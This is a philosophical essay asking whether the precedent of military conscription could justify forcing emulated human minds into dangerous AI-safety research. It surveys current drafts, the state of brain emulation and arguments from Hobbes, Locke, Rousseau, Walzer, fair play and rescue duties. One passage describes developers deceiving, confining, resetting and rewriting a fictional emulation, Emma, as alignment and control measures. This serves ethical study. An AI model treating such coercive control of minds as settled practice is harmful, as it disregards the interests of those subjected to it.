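# Military conscription as a precedent for imposing mortal risk on people and on emulated minds

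## What does military conscription have to do with emulated minds?

Military conscription, or the draft, is compulsory service in the armed forces, enforced by punishment. It lets a state send people who have committed no crime to a front line against their will. The usual defence is that everyone's safety depends on somebody going. The same reasoning could apply to emulated minds, which are human minds copied into software and do not yet exist. Suppose dangerous research on or by such minds were the best hope of averting an AI catastrophe, meaning mass death or permanent loss of human control caused by advanced AI. Could someone force an emulated person into that research, as a state forces a draftee into battle?

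Philosophers have argued about the draft for centuries, and bioethicists have written, though less, about whether people could have a legal duty to be research subjects. Nobody appears to have published work that uses the draft as a precedent for emulated minds. Anyone making that comparison has to combine ideas from existing work, and those ideas need defining first.

### Conscription and where it is in force

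Forces News, a British military broadcaster, describes conscription as a mandatory legal obligation to serve in a country's military. It is the natural precedent for imposing mortal risk on emulated minds because it combines compulsion with a risk of death. Volunteers face the same dangers and, after signing, much the same discipline, but they chose to enlist. Civilian alternative service, which several drafting states offer to conscientious objectors (people who refuse on grounds of conscience to bear arms), is compulsory but involves no fighting. Jury duty is also compulsory, but it takes days or weeks and hardly ever leads to a juror's death.

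Few drafts take everyone. Pew Research Center distinguishes universal service, in which all or nearly all of the target group serves, from selective service, in which the military picks the number it needs from those on the register. The distinction is not always clear in practice. Norwegian law obliges all young people to serve, but only about one in six registrants did so in a given year, and none against their will. Of the 191 countries Pew covered in 2019, 60 had an active draft, 23 (including the United States) had authorised one but were not using it, and 108 had no legal provision for one. Pew found no single reliable and current source on the subject, so the world total for 2026 is uncertain.

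Several European countries have brought back conscription since 2015. Lithuania restored its draft in 2015, Sweden in 2017 and Latvia in 2024, according to IntelliNews' *Military conscription is making a comeback in Europe*. Croatia's parliament followed with a law adopted on 24 October 2025. Men aged 19 to 29 owe eight weeks of basic training, and conscientious objectors owe three months of a civilian programme instead, according to *Short conscription period, big ambitions* (2025) from OSW, a Warsaw research institute. About 800 recruits reported for training in March 2026, according to Trindade Pereira (2026) in *Defence*, who counts at least ten EU members with conscription: Austria, Croatia, Cyprus, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Greece, Latvia, Lithuania and Sweden. Bronic and Sito-Sucic (2026) also list Norway and Turkey, which are outside the EU, among NATO members with a draft.

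Other states have widened drafts they already had. Denmark extended its lottery to women, and on 3 August 2026 about 1,600 recruits began eleven-month terms, up from four months for earlier recruits. Volunteers still fill most places and the lottery fills the rest, according to *Serviciul militar obligatoriu revine în Europa* (2026), a Romanian news survey. Austria is close to lengthening its service from six months to nine, including later militia exercises. The bill had cleared committee by early December 2026 but still needed a vote of the full chamber, according to *Wehrpflicht*, from the Austrian magazine trend. The change was planned to start on 1 January. The civilian alternative, now nine months, would rise to eleven only if too few men chose the army.

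Germany and the United States have taken steps towards a draft but have not reinstated one. Germany suspended conscription in 2011. Since January 2026 the state has written to 18-year-olds to ask whether they would serve. Men must answer but women need not, and enlistment remains voluntary. The letters alone have increased applications for conscientious-objector status. Reuters' *SPD-Fraktionsvize Möller hält Wehrpflicht-Debatte vorerst für beendet* (2026) reports 16,869 between January and October 2026, up from 3,879 in the same months of 2025. A government bill, which had its first reading in October, would also widen the compulsory call-up of reservists in peacetime, according to the Bundestag's *Überwiegend Zustimmung zum geplanten Reservestärkungsgesetz* (2026). The United States has drafted nobody since 1973, though men must register at 18 and can in principle go to prison for failing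 to. Congress ordered automatic registration from 18 December 2026, but the responsible agency withdrew the rule needed to implement it and had not replaced it by November, according to El Cronista's *Automatic draft registration is set to start next month*. A draft would need a new act of Congress.

Most of these European conscripts will train, go home and never see combat. The state gains a reserve that it can mobilise, and it will require them to risk their lives only if war comes. The comparison with emulated minds rests on that wartime requirement. Training alone, such as Croatia's eight weeks of first aid and drone lessons, would be a weak precedent for imposing mortal risk.

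### What an emulation would be

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, use the term whole brain emulation for a computer system that copies a brain's pattern of cause and effect, at whatever level of detail its builders choose. In practice this means scanning a brain and running a software model detailed enough to reproduce its workings. The resulting running mind is the emulation, and the biological person whose brain was scanned is the original. Because the emulation is software, its operators could save its state and restart it from that point as often as they liked. Each emulation started from the same scan or saved state is a copy.

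*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "emulation" for a model that matches a brain's outputs by running the same internal causal dynamics. It calls a model that matches the outputs in some other way a simulation. Its example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style, but if a user asks about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one, whereas a true emulation would find the memory or report that it has none. A chatbot that talks like a volunteer is therefore not an emulation of the volunteer, and the volunteer's agreements and obligations do not carry over to it on the ground that the two share a mind.

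To emulate a brain, researchers would first record its activity while it is alive. They would then preserve the tissue, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, image the slices and trace the wiring. Finally, they would fit a computational model to the recordings and the wiring data and connect it to a real or simulated body. Slicing destroys the brain, so the person being emulated would have to die before the emulation could run. That person could live alongside copies only if someone invented a way to scan at the same resolution without destroying the brain.

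None of this is close for the human brain. Laboratories have complete wiring diagrams for a millimetre-long worm and for the adult fruit fly. For the mouse, the largest dense reconstruction that Zanichelli and colleagues report covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons. The largest human reconstruction is also about one cubic millimetre, and researchers had fully proofread only 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells. Images of an entire human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, at least two thousand times the estimate for a mouse. Recording neural activity is further behind still, and no laboratory has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once, cell by cell.

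A fly's wiring diagram can produce some of its behaviour without training. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, turned a connectome of 172,433 neurons into a spiking network, using the settings of an earlier published model unchanged, and placed it in a simulated body. The simulated fly reached 95 per cent of 32 odour sources scattered behind walls. When the team shuffled the connections but kept each neuron's number and type of links, it reached 18 per cent, so the behaviour depends on the specific wiring. But the connectome alone did not reproduce everything a living fly does. Of 15 pathways with a known role in living flies, seven passed criteria the team had written down in advance. An odour activated 68 per cent of the cells in the fly's smell-learning centre, compared with 5 to 10 per cent in a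 living fly, until the team turned down one class of synapse by hand. The escape circuit worked only after they added an electrical connection that the connectome lacks.

A comparable fault in a human emulation might leave a person in continual distress or confusion, and nobody could tell from the wiring alone. This is an extrapolation from flies, but Bradley and Saad imagine something similar in a fictional emulation that passes through states resembling dreaming or psychosis before it can think coherently. The first risks to an emulated person could arise while they are being created.

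*NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) places a connectome-based model of a primate brain on a ten-year horizon. Bradley and Saad think that fine-grained human emulations may not be feasible for decades, if ever, but that AI could bring the date forward by automating parts of the work. Emulations may arrive long after the danger they were meant to avert if AI stays too weak to speed up neuroscience. If AI becomes strong enough to deliver them early, that danger may already be present, and the pressure to use them would be high.

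### Why anyone would want emulations for AI safety

Emulated minds are appealing partly because they would resemble human minds. The central problem of AI safety is alignment, which means getting a system to pursue what people want it to pursue, and Zanichelli and colleagues note the hope that systems built on the brain's architecture would make this easier. An emulation of a trustworthy person would start with that person's values, so engineers would not have to specify them. How much this helps depends on how faithful the emulation is and on who is emulated. Many people with intact human values have done terrible things when given power, and an emulation that engineers have altered or run for centuries of subjective time is no longer quite the person they chose.

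Emulations would also be a source of labour. The first would take enormous resources to build, but further copies would take comparatively few to run, so a handful of gifted safety researchers could become thousands. Emulations would be unusually convenient experimental subjects too, because researchers could inspect a human-like mind in full, change one parameter at a time and rerun it from the same starting point.

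The same features that make emulations useful also make the research dangerous to them. Bradley and Saad use Emma, the fictional emulation mentioned above, to show what a developer might do. Her makers deceive her about where she is, erase her memory when she makes an undesirable choice, and adjust her neural parameters until she stops making it. They make her feel stress, anxiety or fear in connection with unwanted thoughts, roll her back to earlier and more productive states, and create copies of her that last just long enough to solve one piece of a problem. Bradley and Saad argue that confinement, surveillance and goal modification are mainstays of existing and foreseeable work on alignment, though they do not predict that a typical emulation would be treated as Emma is.

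A soldier risks death, injury and trauma. An emulation could face these in altered forms (deletion, damage to its parameters, induced suffering), as well as harms that no army can inflict, such as being repeatedly reset to the morning before an experiment. If emulations feel nothing and have no interests, drafting one is no graver than running a program. The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes emulation research, lists the moral status of an emulated mind in its *Ethics Framework* among the questions to answer before the technology matures, and Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) treats even the status of emulated animals as uncertain. The question of conscription arises only if we assume that emulations are people in the morally relevant sense.

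### How an argument from precedent works

An argument from precedent starts with a practice that people already accept and extends it to a new case. For emulations it would go like this:

1. Conscription is permissible, at least in some circumstances.
2. It is permissible there for a certain reason, R.
3. R also holds, with enough force, when the person under compulsion is an emulation and the service is dangerous research.

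If all three are true, compelling the emulation is permissible too. Any one of them can be false while the other two stand.

Critics who regard the draft as forced labour reject the first step of the argument. The fact that sixty states had an active draft in 2019 does not refute them, since it shows only what states do, and more states than that had no active draft. But even if the critics are right about the draft, they have not shown that drafting emulations is wrong, because an argument that does not rely on military conscription might still succeed.

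The second step is easier to overlook because nobody needs to settle it in ordinary cases. Two people can agree that an invaded country may draft its young adults but disagree about why. One thinks the draftees owe something to the community that raised and protected them, while the other thinks it is enough that people will die unless they fight. This disagreement seldom shows because a typical draftee is both a member of the community and able to defend it. But an emulation that was started yesterday and has no citizenship might be able to help save a billion lives. The first reason would not justify conscripting it but the second would, and agreement about the draft doesn't settle which reason is right. R may also combine several conditions. Perhaps a draft is justified only when the threat is grave, the conscripts are members of the community, volunteers have run short, and the selection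 is fair. The precedent would then extend only to cases that meet all of these conditions.

The third step can fail even if R is present, because something else in the new case may outweigh it. A short-lived copy might face scheduled deletion, whereas a draftee faces a chance of death. An operator could also draft the same saved state ten thousand times, while a government drafts a person once or a few times. Whatever justifies conscription would not justify these greater impositions without a further argument.

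There are three serious candidates for R. The first is consent. Draftees need not have agreed to anything, so defenders of this view have to find the agreement elsewhere, for instance in the decision to go on living under a state's laws. Consent looks more promising for emulations at first, because the original may have signed a form, but the closer military parallel is then the volunteer who enlists and later wants to leave. The second candidate is membership, on which the duty to serve comes from belonging to, or benefiting from, a political community. Applying this to an emulation requires explaining which community it belongs to and what it has received. The third is danger, on which the duty comes from the lives at stake and falls on whoever is able to save them. Only the danger argument could bind an emulation that had agreed to nothing and received nothing, and by the same logic it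 could bind a foreigner or anyone else with the right skills.

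## Does living under a state's protection create a duty to risk death for it?

The consent and membership arguments both start from what a person has agreed to, or received, by living in a political community. *The Ethics of Conscription* (Arnet 2024) gives the simplest version, in which the state protects people and in return can impose taxes, jury duty and military service on them. But a soldier, unlike a taxpayer or a juror, may lose the life the state was supposed to protect. Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau each tried to explain why someone could still owe military service, and their explanations differ.

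### A duty to risk death or a duty to die

In December 2008 Frank Gaffney, a former US assistant defence secretary, defended the Iraq war on television. He said it was regrettable that more than four thousand American soldiers had to die, but that they did have to, because inaction might have killed more Americans. Baron (2010), in *Dying for the state*, starts from this remark and asks whether the soldiers had any obligation to die.

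Much of the modern debate uses the American political theorist Michael Walzer's phrase "the obligation to die". Baron keeps the phrase for its force but points out that it is inaccurate. States claim that a citizen must go where he may be killed, which is how the seventeenth-century jurist Samuel Pufendorf described the duty. The distinction matters because a reason to accept a risk may not be a reason to accept certain death. People who band together for safety can sensibly agree to take turns on the wall, knowing that some of them will be shot there, but it would be much stranger for one of them to agree to be shot for the sake of his own safety. Baron adds that a low risk does not by itself justify compulsion. A draftee with a one in a thousand chance of dying has less to complain of, but the state must still explain why it may impose that chance on him.

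Baron argues more broadly that writers on just war theory, the tradition of thought about when and how wars may be fought, have stopped asking for this explanation. Modern writers discuss at length when a soldier may kill, but hardly discuss why he must risk being killed. Augustine and Aquinas did address the question. Augustine held that a soldier who kills under lawful orders is not a murderer and that one who refuses is a deserter, and he thought obedience kept a soldier's soul safe even if he died. Aquinas thought people naturally live in communities under rulers, so a good king may send his subjects' sons to war. Both treated the matter as one of "proper authority". Baron argues that over time the phrase came to mean simply that only states may wage war. International law reinforced the change by focusing on which state had attacked which.

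A state's right to wage war against other states does not by itself give it the right to make its own citizens fight. An invaded country may be fully entitled to resist and still owe a particular nineteen-year-old a reason why he should fight.

Baron's complaint of neglect applies mainly to writing that came after the debates over the Vietnam War. Forrester (2014), in *Citizenship, War, and the Origins of International Ethics in American Political Philosophy*, shows that the war led American philosophers, including Walzer and John Rawls, to argue at length about what citizens owe a state at war.

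### Hobbes: protection in exchange for obedience

Thomas Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, after years of civil war in England. He thought that people without a ruler live in a state of war with one another, and that they escape it by agreeing among themselves to obey a sovereign, either one man or an assembly. In its twenty-first chapter, *Of the Liberty of Subjects*, he holds that every obligation comes from some act of the person who has it. His argument about soldiers then runs as follows:

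1. People submit to a sovereign in order to have peace among themselves and defence against a common enemy.
2. The words of submission do not commit anyone to kill himself or another person, so a duty to do something dangerous must come from the purpose of submitting.
3. Where a refusal would defeat that purpose, nobody may refuse. Elsewhere they may.
4. When the defence of the commonwealth needs everyone who can bear arms at once, refusal would defeat its purpose.
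5. In that emergency, therefore, everyone who can bear arms must fight.

Outside the emergency, Hobbes holds that a man whom the sovereign orders to fight may refuse without injustice if he sends a capable substitute. Soldiers who run away from fear rather than treachery act dishonourably but not unjustly. Only a man who has enlisted or taken press money (a payment made to a recruit) loses the excuse of fear, and he may not leave the battle without his captain's permission. The sovereign may still execute a man who refuses, even when the refusal is not unjust, so on this theory a right to punish draft refusers does not show that they had a duty to serve.

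The fourth premise is also false of most modern drafts. An army that needs one young man in ten does not need any particular one, because the commonwealth will survive if he stays home. The emergency Hobbes describes is more like the invasion of a small country, where everyone able to fight is needed.

In *A Review, and Conclusion*, at the end of *Leviathan*, Hobbes is much stricter than earlier in the book. He adds a new law of nature, that everyone must do what he can "to protect in Warre, the Authority, by which he is himself protected" in peacetime. He doesn't mention substitutes, allowances for fear or any condition that the army must need everybody. He also argues that a man who lives openly under a government's protection has tacitly submitted to it, and so owes it obedience even if he never promised it.

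The two passages are hard to fit together. In the chapter on liberty, Hobbes begins with each person's right to preserve himself and asks how much of it he has given up. In the closing pages, Hobbes begins with the protection a person has enjoyed and asks what that person owes for it. One could reconcile the passages by stressing the words "as much as in him lieth", which Hobbes includes in the new law. A timid man has less in him to give, and perhaps he can do his part with money. But Hobbes's reason for the law raises a further problem. He writes that someone who claims a natural right to preserve his own body cannot also claim a right to destroy the ruler whose strength preserves it. This is a good reason not to help the enemy but a poor reason to join the army, since a man who stays on his farm is not destroying anyone. His absence would destroy the ruler only if the army needed every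 man it could get, which is the emergency Hobbes already described in the earlier chapter.

The strongest objection to Hobbes concerns his first premise. People submit to the sovereign in order to stay alive, and a person who wants only to stay alive has no good reason to stand in a battle line. Pomona College's *Liberty of Subjects*, a set of lecture notes on the chapter, makes this precise by ranking the four outcomes for a single soldier:

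| | The army runs | The army fights |
|---|---|---|
| The soldier runs | third best | best |
| The soldier fights | worst | second best |

A soldier does better by running, whatever the others do. But if every soldier reasons this way, the army runs, and they all end up with their third-best outcome when they could have had their second-best by fighting. The threat of execution can make fighting the better choice, and armies have relied on it, but it doesn't show that soldiers ought to obey. Baron adds that a Hobbesian citizen could take an order to fight as evidence that the sovereign has already failed to provide the safety he promised. Hobbes partly concedes this, since he holds that subjects owe obedience only as long as the ruler can protect them.

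### Locke, the soldier's penny and the highway

John Locke is firmer than Hobbes about consent. He holds that people are by nature free and equal, and that nobody can come under another's political power without agreeing to it. But he also accepts that an army may demand nearly everything of a soldier. In section 139 of the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he writes that a sergeant can order a soldier to march up to the mouth of a cannon, where he is almost sure to die, and a general can hang him for deserting, but neither can take any of his money or property.

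Locke lets an officer order a soldier into deadly fire but not take a penny from him, because he thinks even absolute power is limited by its purpose. The officer holds his power in order to preserve the army and, through it, the commonwealth. Obedience under fire serves that purpose, but taking the soldier's money does not. So an officer may send a man into danger to defend the country but not to settle a bet, even if the risk to the man is the same.

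If we take this as an argument for a duty to serve, its premises are that citizens consent to government so that it will preserve them, that it cannot preserve them without an army, and that an army cannot work unless soldiers obey orders that may kill them. It concludes that soldiers must obey. But Locke never explains how the man in front of the cannon became a soldier. If he enlisted, his duty comes from his own agreement. If the state forced him into the army, the need for discipline explains why he must obey his sergeant once he is there, but not why he had to become a soldier.

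Locke's other remarks leave the matter open. He thinks a legislature can have no more power than its people had before they formed a society, and that no individual has an arbitrary power to destroy his own life. So nobody can give the government a right to throw his life away. But each person has a natural duty to preserve himself and the rest of mankind, and he might give the government a right to put him at risk for that purpose. Locke also writes that everyone who enjoys protection should pay a share of its cost from his estate, but only with the consent of the majority or its representatives. Presumably a draft would require the same consent.

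The greater difficulty is that hardly anyone has consented. Locke replies, in the *Second Treatise*'s chapter on the beginning of political societies, that people consent tacitly. Anyone who makes use of a government's territory agrees to obey its laws for as long as he does so, whether he owns land there, lodges there for a week or travels along the highway. This may show that a traveller should obey the local laws, but it seems very implausible that a week's lodging could also commit him to die in the state's defence.

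Locke seems to agree, because he says that tacit consent does not make anyone a member of the society. Foreigners who spend their whole lives under a government must obey it, but they become members only by an express promise. Most people born in a modern country have never made an express promise either, so by Locke's test they have the same standing as long-term foreign residents. His theory therefore applies more easily to an immigrant who swore an oath of citizenship than to someone born in the country.

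David Hume made the classic objection in his essay "Of the Original Contract" (1748). He argued that staying in a country counts as agreement only if leaving is a real choice, and that a poor labourer who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day cannot leave. Hume compared him to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep, and who does not consent to the captain's authority by staying when his only alternative is to jump into the sea. Even Hobbes, who accepted agreements made out of fear, held that a man kept in prison or bonds has not submitted to anyone and may escape however he can. An emulation that could not leave its operator's computers would be in much the same position as Hobbes's captive.

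Some philosophers therefore replace actual consent with hypothetical consent, meaning what a reasonable person would agree to. Arnet explains how this might support the draft. On this argument, a reasonable person would agree to have a government, accept the results of its political process and receive its protection, and conscription is not far removed from these commitments. But he also points out that nobody would accept hypothetical consent as a defence against a charge of sexual harassment. When someone's own body is at stake, their actual consent matters. Hanna Pitkin, a political theorist whose work Baron discusses, goes further, holding that people are obliged to consent to a just government. But then the duty comes from the government's justice rather than from consent.

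Baron doubts that consent theory works even for a volunteer army, the one case where it seems to, because people who enlist to pay for university or stay out of jail may have had few other choices. He notes that between 1990 and 2004 about 18 per cent of active-duty members of the US Army were black, against about 12 per cent of the population in the 2000 census. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, replied in 2005 that recruits' household incomes roughly matched those of the country as a whole. These figures don't settle how free any given recruit's choice was, but they suggest that enlisting is weaker evidence of consent when the recruit had few other options.

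### Rousseau: life as a conditional gift

Jean-Jacques Rousseau's version, in book II, chapter 5 of *The Social Contract* (1762), is the most demanding of the three. He argues that people make the social contract to preserve their lives, and that whoever wants an end must accept the means to it, which here include some risks and even some deaths. Someone who wants to keep his life at other people's expense should be ready to give it up for them when necessary. So when the government tells a citizen that the state needs him to die, he ought to die, because he has lived in safety until then only on that condition. In Rousseau's view, the citizen's life is no longer only a gift of nature but also a conditional gift from the state. Rousseau adds that the citizen is not the judge of which dangers the law should expose him to.

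Rousseau's argument repairs the weak point in Hobbes. A Hobbesian soldier can reason that the bargain stops serving him once the shooting begins. Rousseau replies that the soldier has already received his side of the bargain, during the years when other people stood ready to die for him. In the preceding chapter of *The Social Contract*, Rousseau also argues that the exchange is a good one, because a citizen runs only some of the risks he would face if he always had to fight for himself, and he runs them to defend the state that keeps him safe.

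It is misleading to describe a person's life as a conditional gift from the state. The state may have kept him from being murdered, but it did not create him, and saving a life does not normally give anyone a right to it later. A swimmer rescued by a lifeguard owes her thanks and perhaps much more, but she cannot demand ten years later that he drown. A conditional gift also requires that the recipient could have known about the conditions and refused them, and an infant can do neither.

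Any such duty may also depend on the state and the war. Rousseau had in mind a republic whose citizens make the laws together, so the law that sends a man to war is partly his own. Baron points out that it makes little sense to oblige people to risk their lives for a state that persecutes them. And if the government judges the danger on the citizen's behalf, it can misjudge it or lie about it. Francisco de Vitoria, a sixteenth-century theologian whom Baron cites, thought that a soldier who had honestly tried to find out whether a war was just could obey with a clear conscience even if it turned out to be unjust. That view protects the soldier from blame, but it doesn't show that he owed his service to an unjust war. The political theorist George Kateb has suggested that the obligation can arise only in a war of self-defence.

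### Walzer: some citizens owe more than others

Walzer's "The Obligation to Die for the State" appeared in his book *Obligations* (1970), when the United States was still drafting men for Vietnam. Walzer argues that if the state exists only to keep individuals alive, as in Hobbes, a man who dies for it loses the one thing he wanted from it, so a theory like Hobbes's can't explain why anyone would be obliged to die for the state. From Rousseau he takes the idea that citizens can value something beyond their own survival, a common life that has made them who they are, and people do sometimes find themselves bound to die for such a life.

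Unlike Rousseau, Walzer thinks that nobody else can tell a particular man he must die for a particular moral good unless the man has said so himself. In practice, he infers commitment from how people have lived. Someone who takes part in political life as a citizen has given much stronger signs of it than someone who merely lives in the country. In another essay in the book, he argues that resident aliens owe something for the benefits of residence they have accepted. They should obey the law, and perhaps help to save the society from outright destruction, but they don't owe the state service in wars that it fights for political ends. Walzer thinks that citizens who feel no attachment to the state, and take no part in running it, may be in a similar position.

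*Obligations* (Horowitz, 1970), a review of Walzer's book, summarises Walzer's theory. A person should decide what to do by considering his obligations, which he has only because he consented to them and can discover by examining what he has consented to. Horowitz, a New York lawyer who counselled young men wanting to avoid the draft, raised three objections. First, Walzer supposed that people who break the law on principle usually do so as members of a group, but the draft refusers Horowitz met never mentioned a group and appealed only to their own moral reasons. Second, Walzer's standard of evidence for consent was so loose that only he could apply it, and he never explained whether a person could withdraw consent. Third, a morality that treats keeping promises as the highest value seemed shallow to Horowitz, because a person can promise to do something wrong.

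The second complaint weakens Walzer's argument most in the case of the draft. Suppose a woman votes in every election, marches on national holidays and then, when her call-up papers arrive, says that the war has ended her attachment to the country. If her earlier conduct bound her, Walzer needs to explain why voting commits a person to risking death. If it didn't, anyone can escape the duty by renouncing their attachment.

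Baron's objection is different. Walzer writes that people accept the obligation as part of choosing to live as citizens, but Baron objects that he does not explain why being a good citizen should include dying for the state, as opposed to paying taxes or running for office. Baron also claims that Walzer's conclusion would make the Vietnam draft just, which seems to be the opposite of what it implies. If a man owes his life only when he has in some way accepted that obligation, then the draft wronged the many men who had not. Baron is more convincing when he notes that the theory would have changed little in practice, since the government sent them anyway.

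### Fair play: what if nobody can decline the benefit?

The principle of fair play tries to justify a duty to obey without relying on consent. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in 1955 that when people restrict their own liberty as part of a joint enterprise, they have a right to similar restraint from others who have benefited from theirs. Rawls, who had studied with Hart, developed the idea in a 1963 paper. As Forrester recounts, he wanted to explain why someone who loses a vote should obey the law that won. He argued that if the constitution is just and a person has accepted the benefits of living under it, fairness requires that person to obey when the time comes, much as it requires a housemate who eats the shared meals to help cook.

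Applied to the draft, the argument is:

1. Citizens keep the country safe by a cooperative scheme in which some of them serve when called.
2. Everyone in the country benefits from that safety.
3. Anyone who benefits from a fair cooperative scheme owes a share of its burdens.
4. So a citizen owes service when the call comes.

National defence makes the second premise hard to dispute. An army cannot protect some residents from invasion while excluding others, so a pacifist who wants no part in the army is as safe as everybody else. But this is also where the argument is weakest, because people who cannot decline a benefit have not clearly accepted it.

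Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that receiving a benefit does not by itself oblige you to repay it. In his example, some of your neighbours set up a public address system to play music and tell stories, and assign each adult one day of the year to run it. You have enjoyed the broadcasts for 138 days when your turn comes. Nozick thinks you need not give up your day, because you never asked for the broadcasts and might prefer to spend the day otherwise. If conferring a benefit were enough to create a debt, anyone could throw books into your house and send you the bill.

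Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, thinks that fair play can bind only people who have accepted benefits, not those who have merely received them. Defence reaches people whether or not they want it, so to accept it they must take it willingly and knowingly, understanding that it comes from the cooperation of others and thinking it worth the burdens it places on them. Simmons doubts that many citizens meet this condition. Most hardly notice that an army is defending them, and those who do tend to think they have paid for it through their taxes. He concludes that most people have no general duty to obey their state, a position known as philosophical anarchism. Philosophical anarchists deny that political obligations exist but do not want to abolish the state (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Political Obligation*).

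George Klosko defended fair play against both of them in *The Principle of Fairness and Political Obligation* (1992). Klosko argued that Nozick's example persuades us because a neighbourhood radio show is trivial. Some benefits are so important that we can presume everyone wants them, whatever else they want from life, and physical security is the clearest case. If such a benefit is also worth the burden it places on the recipient, and the scheme distributes benefits and burdens fairly, then people owe their share whether or not they accepted the benefit.

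This is a good answer to Nozick's example of the public address system. Whether it justifies a duty to risk one's life depends on the two conditions about cost and fairness, as an invented example shows. Suppose a country of ten million people drafts 200,000 of them to fight off an invader, and 10,000 of those die. Averaged over everyone the army protects, the risk of death is one in a thousand. But if the draft is a lottery among one million young people, each of them runs a risk of one in a hundred before the draw, and each person drafted runs a risk of one in twenty after it.

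Suppose, too, that conquest would have killed 300,000 people at random, or three in every hundred. Before the draft lottery, even the young are better off with the draft, since it exposes them to a one per cent chance of death and removes a three per cent chance. Someone who is then drafted faces a five per cent chance and would be safer under the invader. The fair-play argument has some force here, because it would be unfair to take part in a lottery that improved your chances of survival and then drop out when you were drafted.

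Now suppose that conquest would have killed 50,000 people, or one in two hundred. The war still saves far more lives than it takes. But the young face a one per cent risk of death in order to escape a risk of half a per cent, while people too old for the draft escape the same risk without taking on any. The war therefore raises the young's risk of death even before anyone knows who will be drafted, and Klosko's condition that the benefit be worth the burden fails for precisely the people the state wants to draft. Conquest might also take away their freedom or their language, and avoiding those losses might make the risk worthwhile for them. Even so, a war can be well worth fighting for the country as a whole while the burden on the draftees exceeds their benefit.

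Age is a problem for every version of the argument that people owe military service as a debt. If they owe it for protection already received, a sixty-year-old owes about three times as much as a twenty-year-old and has had three times as long to accept that protection. The twenty-year-old received most of his as a child. There are practical reasons to draft the young, such as their greater physical fitness, but these show who is useful in a war, not who owes the most.

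Rawls limited the principle to a reasonably just society and allowed that a minority permanently dominated by a majority may no longer have the duty. Forrester reports that some critics thought this far too mild, given how the United States was treating black Americans, and that others thought the principle fitted only an ideal society in which people share benefits and burdens fairly.

### What compatriots might owe each other without agreeing to anything

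All the arguments so far treat the citizen as someone who made a bargain or ran up a debt. Many people who feel bound to defend their country would instead say they are bound because it is theirs, much as they might feel bound to a sister because she is family. Philosophers use the term "associative" for duties that come with a relationship and need not be chosen. John Horton, in "In Defence of Associative Political Obligations" (2006 and 2007), argues that political membership is such a relationship.

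Writing in Cato Unbound (2013), an online journal of the libertarian Cato Institute, Gobry uses this idea to defend military service to the journal's usual readers. He argues that if people had only the duties they explicitly agreed to, they would owe their countrymen nothing that they don't owe to everyone else, a conclusion he thinks nobody really believes. He is right that most people accept some duties they never chose. For example, grown children commonly think they should look after ailing parents, though they never agreed to. But this doesn't settle whether the tie between fellow citizens, who are mostly strangers, is enough like the tie between parent and child to create such a duty.

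Ronald Dworkin tried to fill that gap in *Law's Empire* (1986). He argued that a group's practices create real obligations only if its members can see those obligations as special to the group, owed by each member to every other, and expressing equal concern for every member's well-being. Friends and families can meet these conditions without everyone knowing or liking everyone else, and he thought a political community could too. The conditions also help explain why a gangster might have no duty to die for his gang, even if he feels deeply bound to it and its rules say he must. Gangs seldom show equal concern for their members, and their business is to harm outsiders.

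Simmons has objected that this argument gives too much weight to how people think of themselves. Someone may be taught that he belongs to a nation and owes it his life, and believe it, even if it is false. If he believed he owed his life to his football club, we would look for a reason beyond the belief, and we should do the same here. The reasons usually offered are that the nation has protected him or that he has joined in its common life. These are the fair play argument and Walzer's argument again, and they face the same difficulties.

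How much risk the duty requires is a separate problem. Even in a family, where associative duties are strongest, people disagree about how much danger one member must face for another. Most would expect a mother to run into the road for her child. Far fewer would say that a man must give a kidney to his cousin, and hardly anyone thinks the rest of the family may take it by force. A defender of the draft has to show that compatriots, most of whom will never meet, owe each other more than cousins do, and that the state may enforce that duty. A shared history can make sacrifice for one's country understandable and admirable without giving others the right to compel it.

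Dworkin's requirement of equal concern also limits which citizens a state could call on, because its claim is weakest on those it treats as lesser members. During the Vietnam War, the American draft fell disproportionately on working-class and black men, while students could defer their service. In 1966 Rawls led a group of Harvard professors in protesting those deferments.

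## Can the danger itself create the duty, and how much risk can it demand?

According to the danger argument, people have reason enough to serve if an invader could kill their neighbours, even if their state has treated them badly and may have little claim on their loyalty. People can owe help to someone who will otherwise die even if they have promised nothing, received nothing and belong to a different community. The argument therefore avoids the main difficulties with consent, fair play and membership. But strangers normally owe one another only help that involves little risk or burden, and military service can involve a great deal of both.

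### From a drowning child to an army

Philosophers who write about rescue usually begin with a child drowning in a pond and one passer-by who could save her. In *Duty and Liability*, Tadros asks how much the passer-by must sacrifice to do so. Most people think he must ruin his shirt if necessary but need not die, and they disagree about whether he must lose a toe, a finger or a leg. Tadros isn't sure where the limit is, so he assumes for the sake of argument that the passer-by must give up a finger but not a foot.

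Tadros also thinks that other people may enforce this duty. Suppose the passer-by loves his finger and doesn't care about the child. A second person may threaten him and, if that fails, throw him into the water so that the child can climb out, even though he will lose the finger. Tadros thinks the same is true if the passer-by is unconscious and so hasn't refused to help. The second person may impose any harm that he would have had a duty to accept if awake, but Tadros doubts that she may impose more. If the unconscious man would lose his foot, the fact that he is generous and would have agreed probably isn't enough to justify using him for the rescue.

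Many philosophers think that a person becomes liable to harm only by doing something, such as attacking someone, that forfeits a right. Conscripts have usually done no such thing. Tadros replies that an enforceable duty is enough to make someone liable. High earners in Britain are liable to a higher rate of income tax, though they forfeited nothing by earning the money. He likewise believes that a country may in some circumstances justly draft citizens aged 18 to 40 at random. An 18-year-old chosen by a fair procedure is then liable to serve because she has a duty to. So the innocence of conscripts is not a decisive objection to drafting them, but this reply doesn't show that they have a duty as demanding as military service.

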